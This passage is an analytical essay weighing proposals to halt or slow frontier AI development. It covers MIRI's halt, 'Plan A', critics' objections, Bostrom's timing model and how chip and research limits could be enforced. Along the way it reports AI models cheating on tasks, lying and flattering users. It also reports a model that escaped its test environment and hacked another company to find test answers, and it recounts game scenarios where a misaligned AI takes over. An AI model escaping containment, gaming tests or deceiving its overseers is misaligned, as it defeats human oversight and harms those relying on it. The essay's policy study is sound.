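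A reader of the announcement proposed a shutdown that would do less harm if it collapsed. Governments would destroy much of the world's AI chips, the chip factories, the most advanced lithography machines and the equipment for making those machines, and would disperse the engineers. The reader estimated that rebuilding and then training a frontier model would take 10 to 20 years, long enough to negotiate a new deal. Another reader cited press reports that China, after years of work and with help from former ASML engineers, had finished only a prototype of one of these lithography machines by 2025, and that the prototype had not yet made a working chip.

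One author replied that giving up AI might well be as good as Plan A or better. Their main worry was a secret project with perhaps 100,000 chips. Under Plan A, such a project would fall far behind the legal companies, but in a world that had given up AI it might be the only one making progress. The reader answered that the chips would wear out in about five years and that spies would probably find the project. There would also be no huge datacentres or armies of robots for a secret AI to take over.

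This last point is strong, because under Plan A governments would surround a possibly misaligned AI with the machines it would need to seize power. But destroying the factories would hurt every industry that uses advanced chips, and the country that gave up the most factories would have reason to suspect the others of hiding some. If governments stopped training but left the factories running, as another reader feared, they would build up an overhang of chips.

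### What divides the two camps

Soares calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts that it would work. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he predicts that "humans working with AIs on alignment are likely to converge on wrong answers." He thinks an honest investigation would probably conclude that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like present methods. He also thinks people would press on anyway, though he sees some hope that the evidence would persuade leaders to switch to Plan S.

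Plan A also warns that people will trust a wrong answer. The greatest danger it describes is that regulators will approve a dangerous AI by mistake, most likely in the early years when they have little experience. Kokotajlo says anyone who is really afraid of this should choose Plan S. He prefers Plan A because he thinks that open research and rival experts would make mistakes less likely, and that human researchers alone would be too slow.

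The group has some evidence from about a hundred role-playing exercises, in which people play presidents, companies and AIs. In about ten of them, the United States and China had already agreed in principle to something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. But in roughly two, the players restricted computing crudely and without open research, so few people could study the AIs and little alignment work got done. After a few years, a new administration lifted the limits and a misaligned AI took over. Such games mostly reflect what the players and organisers already believe, but they illustrate how a long stop could waste the time it gained.

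The camps also differ over how bad it would be for a rival to get ahead. On MIRI's premise, it hardly matters whether the first superintelligence is American or Chinese, but it matters a great deal if a superintelligence might obey its owner. Kokotajlo wants legal development to continue partly so that governments can adjust its speed to stay ahead of any hidden project. Under Plan S, a hidden project would get ahead given enough time.

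The scenario gives a secret Chinese project the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips, while the world devotes roughly 100 million to AI research. The authors expect the project to take more than a decade at that disadvantage. But *Additional research for Plan A* reports "substantial uncertainty" about secret projects, and members of the team had different intuitions about them.

Kokotajlo thinks Plan A would prevent a dictatorship at home better than any other plan that leads to superintelligence, because many companies in several countries would have similar AIs and the public could see how they were trained. But he grants that a shutdown might prevent one better still, so fear of dictatorship is not a clear reason to prefer Plan A to a shutdown.

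The remaining disagreement is about how long governments can keep an agreement. Alexander points to the American–Russian nuclear weapons treaties, which lasted a few decades until the last one expired in 2026, and to the Iran nuclear agreement, which barely lasted two years. He concludes that governments should get what they want from a deal within a decade or two. These precedents are less discouraging than he suggests, because the Russian treaties lasted about 30 years, which is the minimum Yudkowsky thought alignment might need, and the Iranian agreement would have been too short for Plan A as well as for a halt.

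Kokotajlo says he might switch to Plan S if he became convinced that governments could keep a deal for decades. The reader who wanted to dismantle the chip industry is more hopeful about a long wait, noting that France and Germany were recent enemies in 1926 and are friends now. The reader argues that if America and China were on similar terms in 2126, they could restart AI development much more safely. Alexander responds to such hopes by warning that every extra decade of delay is another in which a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might happen.

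### Waiting for a danger sign

Before Plan A, many people who wanted caution without an immediate halt favoured a conditional pause, triggered by an agreed danger sign. Advocates of a "surgical pause" argued that stopping earlier uses up time and political support when they are least useful.

A conditional pause is also easier for people who doubt the danger to accept. They can agree to stop if a warning sign appears because they expect it never will. If one does appear, though, they may deny that it counts. To make the promise binding, the parties would have to agree beforehand on the test, who runs it and what happens next, and the test would have to catch a model that was hiding its abilities.

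In July 2026 one of OpenAI's models broke out of its test environment and hacked a separate company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to its test. Many people would have accepted this as a danger sign a few years earlier, but no treaty required anyone to stop when it happened. In the AI Futures Project's games, presidents often let the situation get out of control until an incident, such as an AI escaping from a datacentre, shocked them into cooperating to shut everything down, and Kokotajlo says that by then it was usually too late.

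Plan A includes a conditional pause, since the governments stop in the mid-2030s when they reach the limit of what they can control. By then they have monitors in every large datacentre and several years of practice in acting together. A government that only promises to stop at a danger sign would have to set up monitoring and learn to work with other governments after seeing one, unless it had started before it was worried.

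### If the deal collapses

Plan A could leave the world worse off if the deal broke down. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, compares the plan to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with kindling. The world's computing grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the authors' own estimate, each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. So an explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks if the deal failed in 2033 (5 × 5 = 25 times as fast), and a day or less if it failed in 2040 (about 600 times as fast). Companies would also know of many powerful techniques that regulators had banned, and could start using all of them at once.

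Mutual destruction of chips is supposed to prevent cheating, but Davidson doubts that leaders would go through with it. A president would hesitate to destroy a cheat's datacentres for the same reason presidents refrain from nuclear attacks, which is that the other side would retaliate. Thorough destruction would also have to include the chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which would destroy most of the economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate. Each country would be left with roughly the computing power it owned before the deal, so China would go from having half as much as the United States to a tenth as much.

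Kokotajlo accepts that leaders might lose their nerve, but he replies that they would probably do so only if the AI in question seemed fairly safe, and that even then the world would have gained several years to study the problem. His reply is reasonable if leaders judge the danger well. But the authors' greatest worry is that leaders will judge it badly, and the extra chips would then make the mistake harder to survive.

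Davidson would do the reverse, banning new datacentres and letting algorithms improve slowly. If such a deal failed, companies would still need years to build more chips. Governments could also add chips later if they needed them, whereas making anyone destroy a valuable datacentre would be very hard. Kokotajlo calls this "a very reasonable alternative plan". He still leans towards adding chips, because nobody can uninvent an algorithm and existing safety methods are more likely to fail on new kinds of AI than on larger versions of familiar ones. Spare computing power would also let companies use a safer design even if it were ten times less efficient.

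### How much less fragile it is

Supporters of a controlled slowdown often present it as more robust than a full halt, and it is less demanding in some ways. A deal would have to last 10 or 15 years instead of several decades, and companies would make money throughout. Governments wouldn't have to stop researchers from sharing ideas, and they could tolerate a small number of hidden chips as long as legal development stayed ahead.

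In other respects a joint slowdown requires more than a halt, because regulators would have to keep judging new models while companies with a fortune at stake argued that the models were safe. Another reader of the announcement imagined an American regulator with 200 staff trying to find out why an Indian company's AI seemed slightly cleverer than before. In this scenario, the technique behind the improvement had spread to several other companies by the time anyone reached the president. The reader doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two in this way, but was more confident in their ability to control factories and chips.

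Both plans need Washington and Beijing to agree and to let each other's inspectors in. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A would attract Beijing by giving Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, and that Washington would reject it for the same reasons. A deal that kept America far ahead would appeal to Washington but not to Beijing.

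The plan also has no procedure for settling disputes between the two governments. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic objects that countries sign treaties to get something better than threats and shouting, and would be unlikely to let a rival cripple their economy without knowing how disputes would be settled. The critic adds that radar can show that missiles are in the air, but the sign of a dangerous AI might be a disputed report from a panel of experts. Kokotajlo answers that the authors would welcome a better procedure, and that open research combined with bargaining would still be better than the current situation. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why either government would sign.

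The same critic fears mass surveillance, since in an economy that runs on AI, the monitors could give governments access to nearly everything people ask AIs to do. The plan guarantees full privacy only for a small share of the computing. Kokotajlo says the plan would still work if a much larger share were private. He also thinks every alternative except Plan S would be worse for privacy.

Ryan Greenblatt, another author, thinks the plan is "reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation", because verification and open research would achieve a good deal even if governments did the rest badly. The games in which players restricted computing without open research suggest that it matters which parts governments carry out. Some of the smaller steps Kokotajlo recommends need no treaty, such as tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, and requiring companies to use 80% of their computing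 to serve customers and only 20% for research. He expects a slowdown in America to slow China too, because Chinese companies build largely on American advances.

The authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20%, and Kokotajlo thinks it would still carry about a 15% risk of total catastrophe. Together, these estimates imply a roughly 4 to 17% chance that governments adopt such a plan and it averts catastrophe. Such a plan may well be more likely than a worldwide halt, but people deciding what research to fund or restrict today should not count on either.

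## The case that a pause would do more harm than good

Some people who think AI could be catastrophic would oppose a pause even if governments agreed to one. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made their case in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, her contribution to the 2023 debate. She thought that governments would probably never achieve a worldwide pause, and that enforcing one would create an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny.

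Belrose put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at 1 to 2%. People at MIRI think it is far higher, and if they are right, several of the arguments against pausing fail.

### Whether alignment research needs stronger models

Engineers rarely get a complicated system right at the first attempt, so they watch it fail, change something and try again. Belrose argued that a pause would interrupt this process, because researchers could test their ideas only on models like GPT-4, which she thought they could already align fairly well. She also doubted that anyone could hold back capabilities and still make progress on alignment. For example, training a model to give the answers people prefer makes it both better behaved and more useful.

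Belrose's historical evidence was the period before GPT-3's release in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to study. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy online and ran a few toy experiments. Belrose said that MIRI led the theoretical work and later admitted that it had failed, and that some ideas from those years still mislead people. She expected a pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false ideas would become orthodoxy because no experiment could refute them.

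But the researchers' failure could also mean that alignment is extremely hard, which is the conclusion MIRI draws. Some of the early theory may also have been better than Belrose allows. According to Astral Codex Ten, Daniel Filan objected that Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, one of her examples of failure, had described something like the direction alignment research later took.

Belrose found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be substantially more aligned. She did not count jailbreaks against it, because a person who is trying hard to help is still aligned even if a swindler can fool him. But several later models misbehaved without anyone fooling them. GPT-4o flattered its users in 2025, other models that year cheated on tasks and lied, and in July 2026 an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face to look for the answers to its test.

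These failures also weaken Belrose's argument that training would remove dangerous plans. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates which small change to each weight would most improve the model's score, and makes those changes. She argued that this would almost certainly weaken a secret plan to kill people, since the plan would do nothing to raise the score. But training can strengthen cheating that does raise the score, because a model that cheats to get the right answer receives the same reward as one that works it out, unless somebody notices.

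A commenter raised a different problem, that a model might behave well only in situations like those it was trained on. Belrose agreed that this was the real question but expected good behaviour to carry over to new situations. The Hugging Face attack is evidence against that expectation, although a model can break the rules to pass a test without planning to seize power.

She has better support from recent research by AI agents. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, published in August 2026, describes how Claude agents tried to correct ten faults in other models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents devised training methods, tested them and tried again. For every fault, they found a fix that improved the model's safety scores without making it less capable. The best methods also worked on safety tests the agents had not seen, and on models more than four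 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for human researchers.

Other results from 2026 point the same way. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduced sycophancy and political bias with very little human help. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This task stands in for the future problem of people having to supervise AI smarter than themselves.

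GPT-4 could hardly have done this work, so alignment research seems to have improved with stronger models, at least for faults that researchers know how to score. But a model that was good at hiding its goals might score very well for honesty. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its own product can do alignment research, though its blog also reports that teams of agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do. That would be a problem for any company that planned to give its alignment research to such a team.

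In the August study, agents made models safer without making them less capable, and the report describes no gain in general ability. This counts against Belrose's claim that alignment and capabilities are almost inseparable. But an agent that can run experiments to make a model more honest can probably also run experiments to make it smarter, so the ability to do the two kinds of research may be inseparable even if the results are not.

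An advocate of a halt can use the same study. A pause in 2023 would have left researchers with GPT-4, but a halt now would leave them with the models of 2026, which MIRI's draft would let people keep using. Belrose's objection therefore weakens as models improve. It fails if the next generation is as dangerous as MIRI fears, because nobody would survive to learn from those models. But if the danger is a few percent, giving up better assistants and better models to study is a serious loss.

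### A pause that never ends

In the same debate, Matthew Barnett warned that a temporary pause could become permanent. Germany suspended part of its nuclear power programme for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the suspension became part of a permanent phase-out. However, biologists who suspended some genetic experiments in 1974 soon resumed them. Barnett gave a 10 to 50% chance that society would restrict advanced AI in a way that delayed it by more than ten years and had no fixed end date.

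He expected governments to extend an AI pause by default because nobody could prove that a new system was safe. The longer the pause lasted, the larger the sudden jump in AI capabilities they would risk by lifting it.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, suggests two ways people could postpone superintelligence forever without choosing to. They may put it off each day, like a swimmer who dreads cold water. Or the people in charge may always be fairly young and healthy, and so have a personal reason to wait a few more decades. Bostrom thinks competition would normally prevent this, but he worries more about an international body with wide discretion over timing. The Executive Council in MIRI's draft would be such a body, and either the United States or China could stop it from ending the halt.

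David Manheim, who supported restrictions, wrote in a post quoted by Astral Codex Ten that Barnett had mostly convinced him that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. But he did not believe that governments would keep a policy indefinitely once everyone agreed it was irrelevant. This is reassuring only if people can agree that the danger has passed.

Barnett thought a pause of more than a few decades would probably require a global police state, because governments would have to monitor more and more ordinary computers as computing got cheaper and training methods improved. Based on one estimate of the human brain's computation, he suggested developers could eventually train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost around $1 million in 2023. That is also the level at which MIRI's draft bans new training.

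Belrose estimated that an effective global pause would carry a 30 to 40% chance of tyranny. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, considers this fear silly. He argues that treaties usually fail because governments don't sign them or don't carry them out, and that voters who dislike AI would stop supporting a ban that interfered with their laptops. Manheim added that most treaties do some good and that none so far has led to global tyranny. But no earlier treaty has had to control something that may one day run on a laptop, so the historical record is less reassuring for a halt that lasts decades.

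Suppose permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, and a halt would remove all the risk from AI. On Belrose's estimate of the risk of tyranny, a halt is then worthwhile only if AI would otherwise have more than a 30 to 40% chance of destroying humanity. Her own estimate of that chance, 1 to 2%, is far too low to justify a halt, and so is Amodei's, 10 to 25%. Someone who thinks extinction is almost certain should accept the risk of tyranny. Barnett agreed that if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, a police state would be better, but he did not think the evidence in 2023 showed that one was.

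### Who would hold the power

Quintin Pope, another participant, argued that AI tends to concentrate power even without a pause. AIs are easier to control than people, because their developers choose everything they learn from, can alter their minds directly and don't have to respect their rights. A dictator who now depends on the loyalty of many officials could one day buy loyal AIs instead. The largest companies also have an advantage because models improve as developers spend more on them.

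Pope thought the effect of a pause would depend on its design, though people sometimes cite him as an opponent of pauses in general. A pause that stopped all the leading companies equally would probably spread power by letting smaller ones catch up. Stopping only half of the leading companies would let the others pull further ahead. Astral Codex Ten describes Pope as open to regulation that helps small laboratories and opposed to regulation that puts AI in the hands of a few supposedly safer corporations.

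*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay from the research group fast.ai, warned that regulating the models themselves could create an imbalance of power severe enough to destroy society. This argument becomes stronger as AI becomes more powerful, so expecting AI to be very powerful is not a reason to reject it. But it applies mainly when regulators let some people build or use what they forbid to others, because in a halt without exemptions nobody would legally get the stronger model. Bostrom similarly worries that a pause with an exemption for national security would move AI work into the military and could make a coup easier.

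Recent versions of the argument are often about AI companies. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, criticises a policy under which Anthropic could secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training rival models. Anthropic reversed the policy after complaints, but Konwinski objects that it had assumed the decision was its own to make. He is not writing about a pause, but any permit system would need somebody to decide who may do frontier research, and his objection would apply to them.

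A company can oppose a halt without defending the present speed of development. Amodei wants Congress to slow AI down, but thinks a halt would be undesirable as well as infeasible.

Power could become concentrated even without a pause. *All Watched Over*, a blog essay from July 2026, points out that more capable AI requires more computing, data and electricity, so only a few organisations may be able to afford it. The writer worries that power will end up with those few or with the AI itself. MIRI makes much the same argument in defence of its own plan. But if superintelligence would obey nobody, as MIRI assumes, the only people left to fear are the officials who enforce the halt.

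### The pause that governments would be likely to adopt

Belrose argued that governments would probably impose a different pause from the one its supporters would design. Safety researchers might have to wait for officials to approve their experiments, much as drug companies wait for medical regulators. Developers would exploit the legal definition of a frontier model, perhaps by building models that had fewer parameters than GPT-4 but used them more efficiently. The debate over when to resume could become a culture war with little connection to the state of safety research. She also expected less careful developers abroad to gain ground.

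Bostrom also sees dangers in campaigning for a pause. If governments stop too early, people may conclude that the pause was pointless and refuse to stop later, when it would help more. If governments ignore the warnings and nothing terrible happens, the people who warned them may lose credibility. A pause could also cause a recession, and poorer, more pessimistic countries might be more inclined to fight one another.

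The fear about credibility has been partly tested. Companies ignored the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause, and no catastrophe followed, yet the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence attracted more than four times as many signatures. The public evidently kept listening to warnings after one was ignored. Nobody has tested whether people would react the same way to a pause that governments imposed, paid for and then abandoned.

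These practical objections do not depend on the risk from AI being low, because a badly designed pause could be useless or harmful even if MIRI is right about everything else. But if the risk is as high as MIRI claims, continuing development would be fatal anyway, so the objections are reasons to design a better halt.

### The lives lost by waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom thinks that aligned superintelligence could cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will die without it. Barnett had already argued in 2023 that AI could make people several orders of magnitude richer, and that a pause would postpone this.

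Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are alive now, and leaves out more exotic considerations such as the moral status of digital minds. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have 1,400 with it. The second figure comes from supposing that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

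(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

This compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom also asks how long it would be worth waiting for safety to improve. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe today, and let it fall at a continuous rate *r*, so that after *t* years it is *pe*^(−*rt*). People die at a yearly rate *m*₀ = 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when

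*pe*^(−*rt*) = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

The table applies Bostrom's formula to some invented cases. A fall of 10% means that each year's risk is nine tenths of the previous year's. If the risk is already below the value in the right-hand column, it is best to launch at once. That value doesn't depend on how high the risk was at the start. It is lower when safety research progresses faster, because each further year of waiting then reduces the risk by more.

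| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Wait if risk starts at 10% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3% | 1.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. The recommended wait gets longer if people care less about the distant future or dislike gambling with their lives, and shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. It also gets shorter if society gives priority to the old, the sick and the poor, who have less to lose. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study a system that is nearly ready to launch, so he advises moving quickly to that point and then being ready to pause, probably for months or a few years. This is close to the "surgical pause",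 but he stresses that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

The simple model probably exaggerates the harm of a short delay. It gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year in a population of eight billion, more than three times the actual number. Most people are unlikely to die until late in their remaining 40 years, so they could wait a few years more safely than the model implies.

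Bostrom's argument allows for a long halt if the risk is as high as MIRI thinks. In his model, with a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, the best wait is 31 years, about the time Yudkowsky said alignment might need. If the risk is above 97% and safety research achieves nothing, the best choice is never to launch. Even a pessimist who accepted the model would find some of its results hard to accept, such as launching with a 69% chance of killing everyone.

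In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances. He was 58 when he wrote this and feared that the race to superintelligence would kill him before he reached 65. Bostrom counts the interests of existing people, and Häggström, who is one of them, would rather wait.

The largest omission from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is future generations. Extinction would prevent them from ever existing, while a delay would only postpone their benefits. In a 2003 paper that gave future people full weight, Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than 10 million years. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing*, he says he had planned to analyse this perspective too but left it for later work, which "might never get done".

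Delay also puts future generations at risk, because AI is not the only thing that could destroy civilisation. Alexander gave AI about a 20% chance of destroying the world. But he thought that if people never built advanced AI, there was more than a 50% chance that within a century they would be in severe decline or dead, most likely from engineered diseases. He expected those dangers to take a few generations to become critical, so they are a strong reason to avoid a permanent ban but a much weaker reason to avoid a short pause, which he thought could greatly improve the chance that AI goes well.

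## Whether a halt that is less than total can hold

No halt would be total. Some countries would refuse to sign, inspectors would miss some chips, and some researchers would break the law. A plan that depends on a halt has to work despite these gaps for as long as the halt lasts. The gaps become more dangerous as algorithms improve, because people can then build more capable AI with the same few chips.

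### How long a partial halt would last

Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that a pause would gain about six months if the United States acted alone and a couple of years if China joined it. Estimates from 2026 are similar. In June, Scher guessed that people who rely on openly published methods are several months behind the frontier. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* predicted that open-weight models, which anyone can download and most of which are Chinese, would match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos in 6 to 12 months. Anthropic had described a preview of Mythos in April, so the prediction would put open-weight models 9 to 15 months behind that preview.

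These figures show how closely followers trail a leader that keeps advancing, so they are an imperfect guide to what would happen if the leader stopped. Chinese companies build largely on American advances, as Kokotajlo says, so they might slow down once there were no new ones to build on. They might also have better models than the ones they release, in which case the real gap is smaller. Either way, a partial halt would gain months or a few years, while Yudkowsky thought alignment might need at least 30 years.

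### Why partial adoption may favour the least cautious

The governments most afraid of superintelligence are the most likely to sign an agreement against it. MIRI accepts that, as a result, responsible developers slow down while reckless ones race ahead. If nine out of ten companies would stop when they saw clear signs of danger, and those nine join a halt, the tenth eventually takes the lead. The first company to see the signs will then be the one least inclined to act on them.

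Whether this makes a partial halt worse than none depends on how much caution helps. If a careful company could build superintelligence safely, letting a careless one get there first would be a serious mistake. But MIRI thinks nobody can build it safely with present methods, and that the careful company would therefore also kill everyone, probably sooner. Someone who accepts this should welcome the delay even if it puts worse people in the lead. The objection is therefore strongest for people who already doubt the main argument for a halt.

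Outsiders could weaken a halt in other ways. Companies might move banned research abroad, and researchers might follow it. In 2025 David Luan, the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to develop a frontier model with a very large budget, so a country that attracted a few dozen of them would gain a great deal. Foreign companies with no safety rules could undercut companies in member states, and those companies would then lobby their governments to leave the agreement. A government that doubted it could stop a foreign project might also leave and join the race.

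### Which countries have to take part

MIRI nevertheless concludes that "partial adoption is not a deal-breaker", because so few countries can make AI chips. The supply chain depends on Taiwan's TSMC, the Dutch firm ASML, American designers, and special memory that comes mainly from three South Korean and American companies. If members of an agreement stopped supplying outsiders, the outsiders' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. Outsiders might still rent chips in member countries, but inspectors would be monitoring those chips.

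On this reasoning, Taiwan's signature matters more than those of a hundred countries with hardly any chips. A halt without China would probably fail even if everyone else signed, since China has many chips, some of the leading developers and the beginnings of its own supply chain. MIRI thinks China is making slow progress in copying advanced chipmaking machinery, but an embargo would give it a strong reason to speed up.

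An embargo works only if outsiders don't already have enough chips to train a dangerous model when it starts. Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI, reports in *The Closing Window* that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, although the United States still has most of the world's supply. Governments that expect a halt may also stockpile chips beforehand. The risk depends on the number of chips outside the agreement, not their share of the total, because a country that can train a dangerous model is no less dangerous if the rest of the world has a hundred times as many chips.

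### How better algorithms erode a limit on computing

Algorithmic progress reduces the number of chips that anyone outside the halt, or cheating on it, would need. Scher and colleagues give three reasons for restricting research as well as hardware. First, algorithms improve steadily, so each year a developer needs only about a third as much computing to reach a given level of capability. Second, they also improve in sudden jumps. The transformer equaled about two years of ordinary progress, and another invention like it might arrive with little warning. Third, researchers might find a way of building AI that is very different from present methods and needs far less computing. People learn from much less data than today's models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist.

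The agreement's own limits, a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP and no monitoring below 10²², show how fast the steady gains could erode a halt. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor *r* each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take less than 10²² after

ln 100 / ln *r* years.

If the yearly factor *r* is 3, this takes 4.2 years. Suppose a research ban cuts the effort going into algorithms to 10% of its former level, and the logarithm of *r* falls in proportion. Then *r* drops from 3 to 1.12, and the same change takes 42 years.

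Estimates of the present rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 6 from a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives central estimates between 4 and 8 for Meta's LLaMA models, but the lowest of its ranges starts at 1, which would mean no progress. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. The last column of the table shows how much of the present rate of progress could continue if the hundredfold fall is to take 30 years.

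| Yearly factor | Years until 10²⁴ becomes 10²² | Years if progress slows to a tenth | Share of present progress allowed in a 30-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 | 66 | 22% |
| 3 | 4.2 | 42 | 14% |
| 6 | 2.6 | 26 | 9% |
| 60 | 1.1 | 11 | 4% |

Today's models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP have not caused a catastrophe, so it would not be a disaster if somebody trained one unobserved. But if research continues, a developer could get from 10²⁴ FLOP what takes 10²⁶ today, within a year or two on the higher estimates of progress. Barnett therefore thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

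Officials could respond by lowering the limits, but they would then have to find smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues point out that if algorithms improve threefold each year, the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored has to shrink at the same rate. The draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about five after a year and two after two years, and after three years a single H100 would exceed it. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers. MIRI doubts that this is possible and thinks it would be wrong even if it were.

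The 42-year figure holds only if progress falls in proportion to effort. Progress might fall by less, because researchers in a crowded field often duplicate one another's work, and the people who carried on illegally might be unusually determined. Or it might fall by more, because those people could not publish, recruit openly or use large clusters. Nobody has measured how progress changes with effort under anything like a ban.

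Sudden jumps make the figure less reliable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of computing, to replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer. A halt might therefore seem secure for years and then lose much of its margin at once to a single invention. At a tenth of the usual rate of progress, another saving as large as the transformer's would use up 18 of the 42 years.

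The same paper also finds that algorithms have improved much less for small models than for large ones, which is good news for supporters of a halt. Researchers had estimated a 22,000-fold gain over a decade, or about 2.7 times a year. For training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain may have been only 20-fold, or about 1.35 times a year, and at that rate a hundredfold gain would take 15 years. However, monitoring starts at a level a million times higher, so the rate that matters for the agreement is probably somewhere between the two.

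### Whether inspectors could verify a ban on research

Chip limits alone would not slow research enough, since about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, based that figure on the published experiments behind 36 innovations. The inventors of the transformer trained all their models on one machine less than a tenth as fast as a single H100.

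Barnett's figures understate how much computing researchers used, because they leave out failed experiments, later tests on larger models, and the methods that companies such as OpenAI keep secret. But the researchers had little reason to limit their computing, and might have managed with less if they had needed to. The hardware used for a typical innovation roughly doubled each year, and if that continues, the median innovation will use about 1,000 H100s by 2028. Inspectors would have a better chance of finding a cluster of that size, and researchers limited to eight chips would fall further behind.

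A secret group with only a few chips would also have trouble telling which of its promising ideas matter. Scher notes that many ideas succeed in small experiments but fail in large models, and that several of the most important innovations give different benefits at different scales. If the group tried its ideas on a large legal cluster, inspectors could check the training code for unfamiliar techniques. Scher considers this check one of the most valuable of his 28 measures, although it can't reveal research that people test and use only in secret datacentres.

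The other way to enforce a ban is to watch researchers. According to Scher and colleagues, the leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. An earlier draft, *Article IX* on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, would have inspectors monitor both the employment and the location of former AI researchers, while the November agreement mentions only their employment. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) judged that governments already have the technology to track key researchers, but that surveilling research itself and defining which research to ban both need significant further work.

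Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best way to find secret projects. He suggests rewarding informants as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects in their cases and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. People working on a secret AI project would have another reason to report it if they came to fear that it might kill them.

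Inspections may be less useful than they sound. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but no country has ever done so. MIRI's draft allows at most 20 such inspections a year in each country, and the inspected country has to approve the inspectors.

Scher guesses that a ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10%, but he calls this speculative and says it depends on whether people expect governments to enforce the ban. The guess seems reasonable for companies, which need investors and customers, and whose employees would not want to risk prison. It is less convincing for governments, which could exempt their own researchers from the law and give them secret datacentres. Scher regards such datacentres as the most difficult problem, and is uncertain how easily countries could verify a ban.

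Large secret sites would leave traces. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* that a site running 10,000 advanced chips on its own generators would need about one tanker of diesel a day, and a site with 200,000 would need 20. But military secrecy would make inspection difficult even if there were nothing to find. A government that refused to let foreigners into a military datacentre might be hiding an AI project or only ordinary military secrets, and its rivals would have to decide which was more likely.

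### Training on scattered chips

Chip controls also depend on training being concentrated in large datacentres. If developers could train a frontier model across many small clusters in different places, inspectors could no longer find it by looking for one enormous building, and unregistered chips would be dangerous in combination even if no single owner had many.

Developers are still far from training a frontier model in a decentralised way. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten reported that the largest successful decentralised training run had reached about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and that it had used AI chips. Ordinary devices are much worse for this because they have little memory and the connections between them are slow. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on them would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could commandeer in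 secret.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that governments may lose the ability to detect frontier training within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. It cites startups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across several continents, and research showing that large-scale training can work with about a hundredth of the usual communication between chips. The largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters, and it is unclear whether distributed training can keep up with them.

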